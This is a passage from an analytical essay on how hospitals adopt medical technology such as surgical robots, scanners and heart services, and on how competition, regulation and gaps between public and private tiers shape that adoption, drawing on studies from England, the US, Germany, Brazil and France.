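The first dozen English centres to use robots had good reason to do so, because surgeons cannot test a robot without using one, and a fair trial needs surgeons who have practised. But the NHS could have run a trial in those twelve centres and waited for the result before paying for robots in the rest of the 39. Patients elsewhere would have gone without a benefit that nobody had demonstrated, and they could still have travelled to a centre with a robot.

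By this reasoning, much of the buying between 2010 and 2016 was probably premature for the NHS as a whole. It may still have been sensible for each hospital, since one that waited while others bought risked losing its service. Whether the buying was premature also depends on how likely a benefit seemed at the time, and surgeons with good reason to expect one would have seen less value in waiting.

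Competition may also have improved prostate cancer surgery. In *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes after prostate cancer surgery*, Aggarwal, Sujenthiran and colleagues analysed 12,925 operations from 2008 to 2011. After they adjusted for patients' characteristics, the odds of an emergency return to hospital within 30 days were 54% lower at centres that faced stronger competition. The type and number of operations at each centre did not explain the difference, so robots are unlikely to explain it. The odds of a stay longer than three days were about half as high at centres that succeeded in attracting patients from elsewhere.

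A later analysis, *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes after rectal cancer surgery*, covered 13,996 English patients treated between 2015 and 2019. Where competition was stronger, patients had 27% lower odds of having either of two operations that create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients at centres that attracted patients from other centres had 14% lower odds of readmission within 90 days and 25% lower odds of still having a stoma 18 months after an operation meant to avoid a permanent one.

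The results on rectal surgery are weaker evidence than those on prostate surgery. The researchers examined eight outcomes against two measures of competition, making 16 comparisons. Even if competition had no effect, about one would be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The three results they highlight only narrowly reached it. Patients who travel for surgery also tend to be younger, fitter and richer, so a centre that attracts them may look better than it is unless the adjustments capture all of these differences.

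The prostate result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that competition may improve more than what patients can see. Patients did better where competition was stronger, even though no published figures compared the results of prostate surgery at different centres in those years. Perhaps referring doctors knew which hospitals were good, or city hospitals differed in ways the researchers could not measure. In either case, a hospital under competitive pressure could have bought an unproven machine and also improved the care on its wards.

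### American hospitals and their neighbours

The American studies come closer to testing whether one hospital's purchase leads to another's. In *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, Li, Gail and colleagues examined 554 hospitals in seven states between 2001 and 2008, when robots were new. By the end of that period, 134 had one. They modelled how the timing of a hospital's purchase related to whether its nearest neighbour already had a robot, adjusting for the purchasing hospital's size, teaching status, number of operations and urban or rural setting.

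Hospitals were more likely to acquire a robot if their nearest neighbour had one, with odds 1.71 times as high. If a hospital would otherwise have a 5% chance of buying a robot in a given year, a neighbour's robot would raise that chance to about 8%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of anywhere from 7% to 172%.

Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals*, found the same pattern across whole local areas between 2005 and 2009. A hospital was more likely to buy a robot when a larger share of the other hospitals in its area had one. Teaching hospitals and hospitals with more than 300 beds were also more likely to buy one.

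Competition seems to affect hospitals' purchases of robots more than their use of them. *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status* (Wright, Tergas and colleagues) studied 221,637 patients who had one of five operations at 1,370 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. It measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares. A lower figure means more competition. For example, two equal hospitals give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten give 0.1.

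Wright and colleagues found that men having their prostates removed were 2.6 times as likely to have robotic surgery in highly competitive markets as in uncompetitive ones. For women having hysterectomies, the ratio was 5.3. The link with competition disappeared when they looked only at hospitals that had already performed robotic surgery. This is consistent with competition influencing whether hospitals buy a robot but having little effect on how often surgeons then use it.

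These findings are consistent with an arms race, but the seller's efforts could also explain them. One company, Intuitive Surgical, sold nearly all the surgical robots in the United States in this period. If its sales staff concentrated on one city at a time, neighbouring hospitals would buy robots one after another even if their managers never thought about each other. Li and colleagues adjusted for the features of hospitals but not for these sales efforts. A link between neighbours' purchases also cannot distinguish competition for patients from simple copying, since hospitals that compete tend to know a lot about each other.

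### Patients taken from rivals and patients who are new

Racing to buy a new machine makes sense for a hospital only if the machine wins patients from hospitals without one. Horn and colleagues measured how much this happened at 2,261 American hospitals from 1998 to 2015, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Medicare paid hospitals the same for robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery, so a robot could pay for itself only through extra patients.

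Horn and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in patient numbers at hospitals that bought a robot with the change over the same years at hospitals that had not. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as size, and of any trend that affects both equally. The method relies on the assumption that patient numbers in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the robot. They had moved in much the same way before the purchases, which supports that assumption.

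After buying a robot, a hospital performed about twice as many prostate removals as it otherwise would have. At the average hospital, this meant 7.6 more Medicare patients a year. The number of patients admitted with prostate cancer rose by about 19% in the year of purchase and had roughly doubled by the third year afterward.

These extra patients could have come from other hospitals or been men who would not otherwise have had surgery. To find out, Horn and colleagues repeated the analysis for 306 regions within which patients usually stay for specialist care. They estimated that the total number of surgeries in a region would rise by about 40% if every hospital there went from having no robot to having one. The total would stay the same if robots only moved patients between hospitals.

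Suppose a hospital removes ten prostates a year. On these estimates, buying a robot would raise that to about 20, but if every hospital in the region bought one, each would remove about 14. About six of the ten extra patients would therefore come from rival hospitals, and the hospital would lose them once its rivals bought robots too. This calculation is rough because the hospitals in the study faced rivals with varying numbers of robots, but it shows why buying a robot can look much better to one hospital than to the region that pays for all of them.

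Business stealing can benefit patients if it moves them to a better hospital. The hospitals that bought robots were larger and more likely to be teaching hospitals, which tend to have better results. But patients may do worse if robots spread operations over many small hospitals, because each surgeon then gets less practice. Horn and colleagues found no statistically significant shift towards larger or teaching hospitals.

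Whether the newly treated men benefited is also uncertain. Doctors were increasingly monitoring slow-growing prostate cancers instead of operating, and prostate removals in Medicare fell by 32% over the study period. But robots drew some men to surgery, which can cause incontinence and sexual problems. These men were about four years younger on average than the hospitals' other surgical patients and had fewer long-term illnesses. So robots apparently did not lead hospitals to operate on frail men with little to gain. But the records did not include the stage of each cancer, which is needed to judge whether the younger men needed surgery.

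Horn and colleagues show that buying a robot brings a hospital more patients, some of them from rival hospitals. Their findings do not establish that managers bought robots to attract patients, although Medicare's payment rules gave them little other financial reason to buy one.

### Heart services and who owns the hospital

American data also allow a comparison between public and private hospitals. In *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion*, Horwitz, Hsuan and Nichols (2017) studied when hospitals began to offer three heart services between 1996 and 2014. Diagnostic angiography uses dye and X-rays to find blocked arteries. Angioplasty opens a blocked artery with a balloon, and bypass surgery sends blood around the blockage. The researchers counted any hospital within an hour's drive as a competitor.

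They found that a hospital was less likely to add a service if more of the people around it could already get it at another hospital, but much more likely to add it if competitors were adding it in the same year. In one calculation, competitors' adoption raised a hospital's yearly chance of starting bypass surgery by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of about 1%. For the other two services, the increase was about 3 points, from a base of just over 2%.

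The second effect was stronger, so new services tended to open where patients already had access to them. Horwitz and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which the same number of new services went to hospitals chosen at random. Random placement would have brought more people within reach of care than the hospitals' own choices did.

The timing is a reason for caution, because few hospitals could plan, staff and open a heart surgery unit within months of learning that a neighbour had opened one. The hospitals may have known of each other's plans well in advance, or something else may have prompted both. Horwitz and colleagues accept that a local conference, or a campaign by a maker of stents (the small tubes that hold arteries open), could produce the same pattern. They consider local growth in demand a less likely explanation, because they adjusted for the size and age of the population.

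Ownership strongly affected how often hospitals added a service. The table shows the average yearly chance that a hospital without a service would add it, and how that chance differed for for-profit and government hospitals compared with private nonprofit ones.

| Service | Average yearly chance | For-profit hospitals | Government hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic angiography | 2.39% | 2.02 points higher | 0.97 points lower |
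| Angioplasty | 2.13% | 1.32 points higher | 0.84 points lower |
| Bypass surgery | 0.97% | 0.85 points higher | 0.58 points lower |

Heart procedures are profitable, so government hospitals may add fewer of them because they care less about profit or have less to invest. These figures therefore do not show that public ownership protects hospitals from the arms race. That would require evidence that government hospitals react less when a rival adds a service. Horwitz and colleagues tested whether ownership changed hospitals' reactions and got mostly inconclusive results. The main exception was that for-profit hospitals were 4.6 percentage points more likely than nonprofits to add angioplasty when competitors added diagnostic angiography.

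These services also show that an arms race can involve a useful technology. Horwitz and colleagues cite an estimate that invasive heart procedures account for about a third of a large fall in deaths from coronary heart disease, but also a combined analysis of trials that found no evidence that stents worked better than drugs alone as the first treatment for patients with stable heart disease. If competition leads hospitals to offer more of a good treatment than their area needs, they may use some of the extra capacity on patients who don't benefit.

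Hospitals can also adopt a technology too soon without much competition. Horwitz and colleagues describe a study by Ladapo and others, who found that American hospitals widely bought a new type of CT scanner for heart patients before there was evidence that it helped those patients. But Dreger, Langhoff and Henschke (2021) report in *Adoption of large-scale medical equipment* that hospitals in competitive markets were less likely to buy the scanner, and they found a similar pattern in Germany.

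### Scanners in German hospitals

In 1997, Germany abandoned its attempt to plan the number of large scanners. Hospitals have mostly made their own decisions since, although the federal states still pay part of the cost. The number of CT, MRI and PET scanners in German hospitals rose from 1,058 in 1997 to 2,688 in 2017.

Dreger and colleagues studied which hospital sites had at least one scanner of a given type (CT, MRI or PET) between 2010 and 2017. For each site, they counted the other sites with the same type of scanner within a drive of 30 minutes for CT, 45 for MRI and 60 for PET. For each additional nearby site with that type of scanner, a site's chance of having one was lower by 0.1 percentage points for CT, 0.2 for MRI and 0.4 for PET.

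An arms race should produce the opposite of the German result, but the German and American findings may differ because the machines were at different stages of adoption. CT scanners reached German hospitals in the 1970s and MRI scanners about a decade later, so by 2010 an MRI scanner did little to set a hospital apart. A hospital near several others with scanners could send its patients there, and would have had fewer patients to pay for a scanner of its own. Horwitz and colleagues found a similar effect when local people already had access to a heart service. The American robot studies, by contrast, mostly cover the years when a robot was still a novelty.

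Public hospitals may be an exception in the case of MRI. Dreger and colleagues allowed the effect of nearby scanners to differ by ownership, using private not-for-profit hospitals as the baseline. For these, the estimated effect of each nearby MRI site on the probability of having a scanner was −0.002. For public hospitals, the model adds 0.004:

−0.002 + 0.004 = +0.002

Each nearby site with an MRI scanner was associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points in a public hospital's chance of having one. The average site had about 11 such neighbours. Compared with having none, having 11 was associated with a chance about 2 points higher for a public hospital and about 2 points lower for a not-for-profit one. By comparison, doubling a hospital's number of beds was associated with an increase of almost 8 points.

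It is much less certain that the effect for public hospitals is positive than that the two kinds of hospital differ. The difference of 0.004 has a standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, of 0.001, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect for public hospitals is the sum of two uncertain estimates, and Dreger and colleagues give no standard error for it. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the sum's standard error would be about 0.0014, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.005. The errors in such pairs of estimates often partly cancel out, which would narrow that range. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the unrounded sum could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003.

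The same test showed no significant difference between public and not-for-profit hospitals for CT or PET scanners. Few sites gained or lost a scanner during the study, so the test mostly compares different hospitals and cannot show whether a public hospital bought its scanner after its neighbours did. The MRI result is a reason to study public hospitals separately, but it is weak evidence that competition makes them buy scanners.

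### What staff say about buying robots

Interviews can reveal motives that purchase records leave out. For *Barriers and enablers to the effective implementation of robotic assisted surgery* (Lawrie, Gillies and colleagues, 2022), Lawrie interviewed 35 people involved with surgical robots, mostly in the NHS. They included surgeons, nurses, managers, policy-makers and representatives of the companies that sell robots.

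Some said seeing robots in other hospitals had influenced their hospital's decision to get one. An industry representative recalled that, in prostate surgery, "every patient went where there was a robot". This agrees with what Aggarwal and colleagues found in the records of English patients.

Hospitals also wanted robots in order to compete for staff. Interviewees often mentioned recruitment as a reason to buy, especially in places that struggle to fill posts. One surgeon knew colleagues who had given up because their trust would not invest in robotic surgery. Other interviewees mentioned reputation. A specialist who led on robotics in their field thought the biggest driver in the NHS was the wish to "promote your organisation through the introduction of new technology".

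These motives matter most when the people who approve a purchase cannot judge the evidence. A policy-maker told Lawrie that surgeons can persuade managers there is evidence for robots "when there isn't". A few interviewees called surgical innovation "eminence driven", meaning that a respected surgeon's opinion could count for more than trial results.

Staff also described many obstacles to buying robots, including sceptical managers, high costs and an NHS that was slow to change. Many supporters of robots believed that patients recovered better, which is a reason to buy one even without a rival. Lawrie and colleagues found many of their interviewees through a Royal College of Surgeons network for robotic surgery, and only two of the 35 were service managers. So the interviews show that people gave rivalry as one of the reasons for buying robots, but they can't show how many purchases it decided.

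Several interviewees argued that a robot was worth its cost only if the hospital "sweated the asset", meaning used it as much as possible. A hospital that bought a robot mainly to keep up with its neighbours would then have a financial reason to use it on more patients, whatever the evidence for each type of operation.

### Rules that limit purchases

Governments can try to stop an arms race by making hospitals get approval before buying equipment. Many US states require a certificate of need, official approval to open or expand a facility or to buy certain equipment. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 New York law. Congress pushed other states to follow in 1975, hoping to limit costs and wasteful duplication, but withdrew its support in 1986. In January 2024, 35 states still had some version of the rule.

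In Connecticut, for example, a hospital must announce its plan in a newspaper at least 20 days before it applies. Officials then take up to 30 days to check that the application is complete, and can repeat this step if they ask for more information. A 90-day review follows, and a public hearing can extend it.

Most states also let other interested parties, including competitors, argue against an application. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that critics call this the "competitor's veto". A hospital can therefore compete by blocking a neighbour's purchase, even though the rule was meant to prevent wasteful rivalry.

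Certificate-of-need rules have had mixed success in slowing the spread of equipment. Jacobs, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Certificate of need regulations and the diffusion of intensity modulated radiotherapy*, concluded that the rules created no significant barrier to an expensive form of radiation treatment. Stratmann and Baker (2016), in *Are Certificate-of-Need Laws Barriers to Entry?*, found that the rules were associated with less scanning by clinics and other providers outside hospitals, but not with less scanning by hospitals. This suggests that the rules may protect hospitals from new competitors more than they restrain the hospitals themselves.

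The rules were even less likely to slow the spread of surgical robots. Horn and colleagues report that in most states a robot cost too little to require a certificate. It cost about $2 million, well below the price of a new heart catheterisation laboratory. The rules were designed to prevent hospitals from racing to buy equipment, but they largely did not apply to the best-documented American case of it.

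There is better evidence that the rules reduce unnecessary use of scanners. In *Technology Regulation Reconsidered*, Horwitz, Nichols and colleagues (2024) compared Medicare patients on either side of borders between states with and without certificate rules for scanners. People a few miles apart are likely to have similar health and incomes, so a sudden change in scanner use at the border probably reflects the rules. The sample included about 2.4 million people who lived within 50 miles of such a border between 2009 and 2014.

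Patients on the regulated side were about 2% less likely to have an MRI scan and equally likely to have a CT scan. But they were 20–26% less likely to have scans that doctors consider of little value, such as those for ordinary back pain. High-value MRI scans were equally common on both sides, while high-value CT scans were about 6% less common on the regulated side. The rules thus seem to have prevented many more low-value scans than high-value ones. However, these figures measure how many scans patients had, so they do not show that any particular hospital delayed buying a scanner.

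In their review of the wider literature, Courtemanche and Garuccio find that certificate rules usually reduce the number of competing facilities and appear to hold back the expansion of existing hospitals. Most studies of procedures done only in hospitals find that the rules either don't affect quality or make it worse. The findings on quality are more favourable to the rules for treatments that patients can have elsewhere. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in whether the rules survive. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that the rules' effects are hard to isolate because states with and without them differ in many other ways.

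In *Stress Testing Cardiac Care Markets through Deregulation*, Arnold, Richards and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after Medicare allowed more heart procedures outside hospitals. State rules limited how many new facilities opened. Those that did open took patients mainly from the cheapest existing providers rather than from expensive hospitals, which raised Medicare's spending by about $2.5 million.

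Several states have recently loosened their rules for scanners. Tennessee has ended its certificate requirement for MRI services, Radiology Business reported in *State scales back certificate-of-need law*. China has used a stricter system. *Equity assessment of the distribution of CT and MRI scanners in China* describes national limits on the number of large machines and a rule that hospitals needed a licence before buying one.

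Even a well-enforced certificate rule may do little about premature deployment, because officials mainly ask whether an area needs another machine. The rule could allow a machine that nobody has shown to work while blocking a proven one that a neighbouring hospital already owns. The phased introduction that NHS England recommended for robots would have addressed premature deployment more directly, by limiting early use while evidence accumulated. It would have had much effect only if NHS England had imposed it before most hospitals bought their robots.

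## Who gets new medical technology first: public and private tiers

Public hospitals can also face pressure to catch up with hospitals that are not competing for their patients. Many countries have tiers of health care, usually a public one for most people and a private one for those who have insurance or can pay. If the private tier gets a new technology first, patients, doctors and voters can see what the public tier lacks. A public hospital may then hurry to buy the technology because the gap looks unfair, even if it would lose no patients by waiting.

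### How a technology moves between tiers

New medical technology usually costs more than what it replaces, so it tends to spread first where someone will pay the difference. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* estimates that robotic rectal surgery costs $1,000–3,000 more per operation than laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. A private hospital may be able to charge this to an insurer or a patient, while a public hospital on a fixed budget has to spend less on something else.

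The first patients take most of the medical risk, because their surgeons are still learning and nobody knows how well the treatment will work after ten years. Patients in the tier that waits avoid the early mistakes, but if the treatment works, they benefit much later.

The public tier often follows the private one once a public insurer agrees to pay for a technology. In Japan, robotic rectal surgery increased rapidly after national health insurance began to cover it in 2018, according to *Contemporary Regional Disparities in Robotic‐Assisted Rectal Resection in Japan*.

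A public insurer can also commit to paying for a technology before it reaches the market. Drug-eluting stents release a drug that helps stop the artery from narrowing again. Medicare announced in August 2002 that it would pay hospitals more for them, eight months before American regulators approved them. Bayindir and Karaca Mandic (2016), in *Medicare and Private Insurance Variations in New Medical Technology*, examined 390,649 hospital stays in which patients received stents, across 11 states. In 2004, doctors used the new type in 72% of stays that Medicare paid for and 81% of those that private insurers paid for. In 2005 the figures were 81% and 88%, so Medicare patients were about one year behind privately insured patients.

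Part of that gap may reflect good medical judgement. Nearly 90% of the Medicare patients were 65 or older, while about 80% of the privately insured were between 45 and 64. Patients with the new stents had to take anti-clotting drugs for at least a year, which is dangerous for people who bleed easily. The percentages are not adjusted for such differences.

Hospitals that used the new stents more for one group also used them more for the other, and the correlation between the two rates was 0.97 in 2004. When both groups use the same hospitals, a technology introduced for one is soon available to the other. Gaps can last much longer when each tier has its own buildings, machines and staff.

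### The inverse equity hypothesis

Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed the inverse equity hypothesis in *Explaining trends in inequities*, drawing on studies of child health in Brazil. They suggested that new public health programmes reach richer people before poorer people, so the gap between rich and poor widens at first. *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region* adds that the gap narrows when the poor gain access and the rich have little left to gain.

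To see why, suppose a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches the last few patients. The public tier follows the same path as the private tier, five years later.

| Year | Private patients with access | Public patients with access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 15 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
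| 20 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 25 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The gap grows more than sevenfold and then shrinks, even though the public tier is never more than five years behind. A widening gap therefore does not by itself show that the public tier's delay is growing, and a minister who treats it as an emergency may be reacting to the normal middle stage of diffusion.

In *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) used 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare how often richer and poorer women gave birth in a health facility. The gap was widest where about half of all births took place in a facility. Below that level, the richest fifth of women had pulled ahead of everyone else. Once the national figure reached 60%, the main pattern was that the poorest fifth lagged behind everyone else. Because there were only about three surveys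 per country, much of this pattern comes from comparing countries at different stages, so a particular country may not follow it.

Governments can change who gets new medical technology first. Peru introduced three new vaccines in its poorest regions first, beginning in 1998 with one against the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* type b. Silva, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*, analysed surveys of 49,023 young children. Between 2004 and 2009, coverage of that first vaccine was about 3 percentage points higher in regions where the share of children in poor households was 10 points higher. By 2018–2022 the other regions had caught up.

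The policy changed which regions got the vaccines first, but children from richer families were still more likely to be vaccinated. Nationally, the gap in coverage for the same vaccine between the richest and poorest children was about 13 percentage points in 2004–2009 and 7 in 2018–2022. The policy also covered vaccines that already had good evidence behind them. Giving poor regions an unproven product first would have made their children bear the risk of early use.

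### Scanners and mammograms in Brazil

Brazil's public health system, the SUS, is free to everyone, but 28.5% of Brazilians also have private insurance. *Computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging in Brazil* (Alencar, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sectors' scanners and examinations from 2015 to 2021.

| | 2015 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CT scanners | 529 | 807 | 53% |
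| Private CT scanners | 2,687 | 4,025 | 50% |
| Public MRI scanners | 99 | 182 | 84% |
| Private MRI scanners | 1,549 | 2,429 | 57% |
| Public CT examinations | 3.6 million | 7.6 million | 110% |
| Private CT examinations | 6.6 million | 9.4 million | 41% |
| Public MRI examinations | 0.41 million | 0.73 million | 77% |
| Private MRI examinations | 6.5 million | 7.8 million | 20% |

The public sector grew faster on all of these measures, although the study's abstract states the opposite. But the public sector started so far behind that the private sector's lead in CT scanners still grew from 2,158 machines to 3,218.

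Brazil's health ministry sets targets of 10 CT scanners and six MRI scanners per million people, or about 2,134 and 1,281 machines for the 2021 population. Public machines alone met 38% of the CT target and 14% of the MRI target that year, up from 26% and 8% in 2015. The private sector, which served a minority of the population, had almost 190% of the target number of each. It missed some targets in the north and north-east in the early years, but exceeded them in every region by 2021.

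Comparing the public sector with a target for the whole population exaggerates its shortfall. It had 53% of the CT scanners and 20% of the MRI scanners needed to serve only the 71.5% of people without private insurance.

Counting machines by owner is also misleading because private facilities scan public patients too, as Canabrava, Nunes and Pazin Filho (2024) point out in *The importance of the medical imaging technology park*. If the 807 public CT scanners had done all the publicly funded scans in 2021, each would have averaged about 26 a day over the whole year, while the private scanners would have averaged six. Private scanners therefore probably did many of the publicly funded scans.

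The examination figures are a better guide to access because they are broken down by who paid. The ministry expects 30 MRI examinations a year per 1,000 people. In 2021, people with private insurance had about 129 per 1,000, more than four times the expected number, while everyone else had about five, roughly a sixth of it.

The private rate would be a poor goal for the public sector. Reaching it would take about 27 times as many publicly funded MRI examinations as in 2021, and some would not help patients. Alencar and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of imaging in the United States and Canada is unnecessary, and they ask whether Brazil's private sector has the same problem. They could not check because their records do not include the reasons for the scans.

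Of the 278 CT scanners that the public sector added in six years, 209 came in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its number of MRI scanners grew by only 23 in those two years, although it was much further behind the private sector in MRI. This is weak evidence that the gap did not drive the purchases, because if it had, a surge would have been more likely in MRI.

Mammogram (breast X-ray) rates show how much the gap between public and private care can vary within one country. In *Inequalities in mammograms and cervical biopsies provision*, Dias, Baracat and colleagues (2026) calculated how many mammograms each sector provided in 2024 per 100,000 women it covered.

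| Region | Privately insured women | Women relying on the SUS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9,311 | 2,061 | 4.5 |
| North-east | 14,002 | 4,426 | 3.2 |
| Central-west | 10,597 | 3,759 | 2.8 |
| South-east | 15,971 | 7,889 | 2.0 |
| South | 19,500 | 6,820 | 2.9 |
| Brazil | 15,511 | 5,734 | 2.7 |

These rates cover women of all ages, including many too young for routine screening. Among women aged 50 to 69, the national rates were 36,485 and 16,770, a ratio of 2.2. Age therefore explains some of the national gap, but far from all of it.

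A woman's access to mammograms could depend more on where she lived than on who paid. Women relying on the public system in the state of São Paulo had 10,276 mammograms per 100,000, more than privately insured women in the north. The north also has fewer than half as many gynaecologists and obstetricians per woman as the south-east, and states with more of these specialists generally provided more mammograms. This may be only because richer states have more of both. But if a ministry responds to the gap by sending machines to the north, there may be too few staff there to use them.

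### Robotic surgery by insurance, income and ethnicity

*Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients* (Bonner, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) found that privately insured patients in the United States did not generally get robotic surgery before Medicare patients, even though private insurers pay hospitals on average more than twice what Medicare pays. The study covered two kinds of hernia repair and operations to remove part of the colon or the rectum, in about 1.7 million Medicare patients and 616,000 privately insured ones. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the share of robotic operations rose from 0.5% in 2010 to 11.9% in 2018 for Medicare patients, and from 0.3% to 9.2% for the privately insured.

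Although the totals don't show this, by 2018 privately insured patients were more likely than Medicare patients to have robotic surgery for three of the four operations. For groin hernias, the rates were 5.5% for privately insured patients and 1.3% for Medicare patients. Medicare patients were more likely to have it only for abdominal wall hernias, at 13.8% against 8.7%.

*Disparities in access to and outcomes of minimally invasive surgery* (Johnson, Fazal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 American studies of keyhole and robotic surgery. Patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were generally less likely than privately insured patients to get either kind of surgery. Results for Medicare were mixed. Two of three studies found that keyhole or robotic surgery became more common after states expanded Medicaid eligibility, which suggests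 that insurance makes a difference. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and some of the reviewers work for the robot maker Intuitive Surgical, which would profit from wider access.

Access can also be unequal within the public tier. Morton, Simpson and Humes (2023), in *Regional variations and deprivation are linked to poorer access*, studied 93,735 planned bowel operations that the NHS provided or funded in England between 2006 and 2020. Of the 1,015 robotic operations, 30.5% were on patients from the least deprived fifth of areas and 13.4% on patients from the most deprived fifth.

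That comparison makes access look more unequal than it was, because people from the least deprived areas had more bowel surgery of every kind. Surgeons used robots in 1.4% of bowel operations on people from the least deprived areas and 0.9% of those on people from the most deprived areas, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Location probably explains part of the gap. In 2019, the share of operations that used robots ranged from 0.6% in the South West to 7.3% in South Central England. Morton and colleagues suggest that richer patients may seek out robotic surgery or live nearer to the hospitals that offer it. Maynou Pujolras and colleagues found that hospitals in wealthier areas were more likely to buy robots, which supports the second explanation.

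In France, public hospitals have led in the use of robotic surgery. *Robotic surgery in France* (Saiydoun, Micicoï and colleagues, 2026) found that public university hospitals accounted for 54% of hospital stays for robotic surgery in 2021 and 2022, and private hospitals for 38%. More than 27% of these stays were in the Paris region, while several other regions had fewer than 100 robotic operations a year. Access in France may depend more on a patient's distance from a large teaching hospital than on the divide between public and private.

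*Disparities in robot utilization in colorectal surgery* (Donaldson, Jochum and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing gap between ethnic groups in the use of robotic surgery in the United States. The study covered 125,776 patients who had planned bowel or rectal surgery between 2013 and 2020. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the odds of having robotic surgery were 1.51 times as high for White patients as for non-White patients in 2014, and 1.96 times as high in 2020.

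The evidence that the gap grew is weaker than these figures suggest. When Donaldson and colleagues compared each ethnic group with White patients year by year, only patients of unknown race differed consistently from White patients. Patients of unknown race made up 15% of the total, more than all patients recorded as non-White, and the yearly comparison of White and non-White patients appears to count them as non-White. If hospitals that leave race blank also have fewer robots, a difference between hospitals would look like a difference between races. Over the whole period, White patients still had higher odds of robotic surgery, but only about 1.2 times those of non-White patients. The study did not compare patients by insurance.

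### When a gap is a good reason to hurry

Public hospitals have a fair reason to hurry when they lack a technology that works. Doctors already know what MRI scans can detect, so a Brazilian hospital would learn little about their value by waiting another five years. The delay would harm its patients, most of whom could not afford to go elsewhere. Public patients may also have more to gain from new technology. Morton and colleagues note that deaths from bowel cancer are highest in the most deprived parts of England, where patients were least likely to get keyhole or robotic surgery.

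But the harm a gap does depends on the treatment's effect as well as the gap's size. Suppose 60% of private patients and 20% of public patients get a new treatment, and each tier has 1,000 patients. If the treatment saves one life per 100 people treated, the gap leads to four extra deaths in the public tier. If it has no effect, the gap causes no deaths and the public tier has saved money. If it kills one person in 100, the private tier has four extra deaths.

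The harm from unequal access to surgical robots is therefore hard to judge. In Donaldson and colleagues' study, patients who had robotic surgery had fewer complications and 28% lower odds of dying within 30 days. But surgeons chose who got it, and the database lacked reliable information on how advanced each cancer was. Some of the difference could be because the patients who had robotic surgery were healthier to begin with. The trial of prostate surgery showed that a robot's advantages can be hard to find when patients are assigned at random.

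These studies provide almost no evidence that a gap between tiers makes public hospitals careless. They count machines, scans and operations, but do not record whether a hospital trained its staff properly or checked the evidence before buying a machine, or whether managers had the private sector in mind when they bought it. Brazil's public sector lagged far behind the private sector for years and still bought few MRI scanners, which looks more like a shortage of money than a rush. Cheap AI software might be different, because a tight budget would be less of an obstacle to buying it.

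Researchers could test whether inequality weakens safeguards by comparing public hospitals near well-equipped private ones with similar public hospitals elsewhere. They would need to record when each hospital adopted a technology and what it checked beforehand.

### The advantage of being late

Patients who get a new treatment late sometimes avoid harm. From about 2006, American surgeons increasingly used keyhole or robotic methods for radical hysterectomy, an operation that treats some early cervical cancers by removing the womb and the tissue around it. ECRI's *Minimally Invasive Surgery for Cervical Cancer Linked to More Deaths* (2018) describes a trial that assigned 319 women to these methods and 312 to open surgery. Three years later, 91% of the women in the keyhole or robotic group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 97% in the open surgery group.

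A second study, by Alexander Melamed and colleagues, looked at 2,461 American women who had the operation between 2010 and 2013. The medical news site MDedge reported that 9.1% of women died within four years of the newer surgery, compared with 5.3% after open surgery. The women who got the newer surgery were more often white, privately insured and from richer areas, so in this case better access to new technology meant a higher risk of death.

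A public tier five years behind would still have made the mistake. The trial's results appeared about 12 years after the newer methods began to spread, and by then such a tier would have adopted them too. A hospital benefits from being late only if it sees the evidence in time, which is difficult when private hospitals do not share their results. For example, the English hospital records that Morton and colleagues used leave out operations that the NHS did not fund.

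Even when the evidence is available, the public tier may copy the private tier's mistakes. Barros, Victora and colleagues (2019), in *Antenatal care and caesarean sections*, studied births in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 1982, 1993, 2004 and 2015. A caesarean can save the life of a mother or baby, but an unnecessary one exposes both to avoidable risks. By 2015, 94% of private births were by caesarean, and the public rate had risen from 24% in 1982 to more than half. Barros and colleagues note that caesareans are convenient to schedule and that people tend to see them as safe and technologically sophisticated.

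Over the same period, the share of the poorest fifth of mothers who had at least six check-ups during pregnancy rose from 45% to 70%. Among the richest fifth it rose from 85% to 96%, so the gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 26. The gap in caesarean rates grew from 27 points to 36. More check-ups are good for poorer women, but raising their caesarean rate to match that of richer women would expose more of them to needless surgery.

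Some private hospitals have since tried to reduce their caesarean rates. According to *Trends in cesarean section rates in Brazil by Robson classification group, 2014-2020*, the rate fell slightly in private services over those years but rose in public services among women whose circumstances favoured a vaginal birth.

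## Surveys of hospital AI: who adopts it and who tests it

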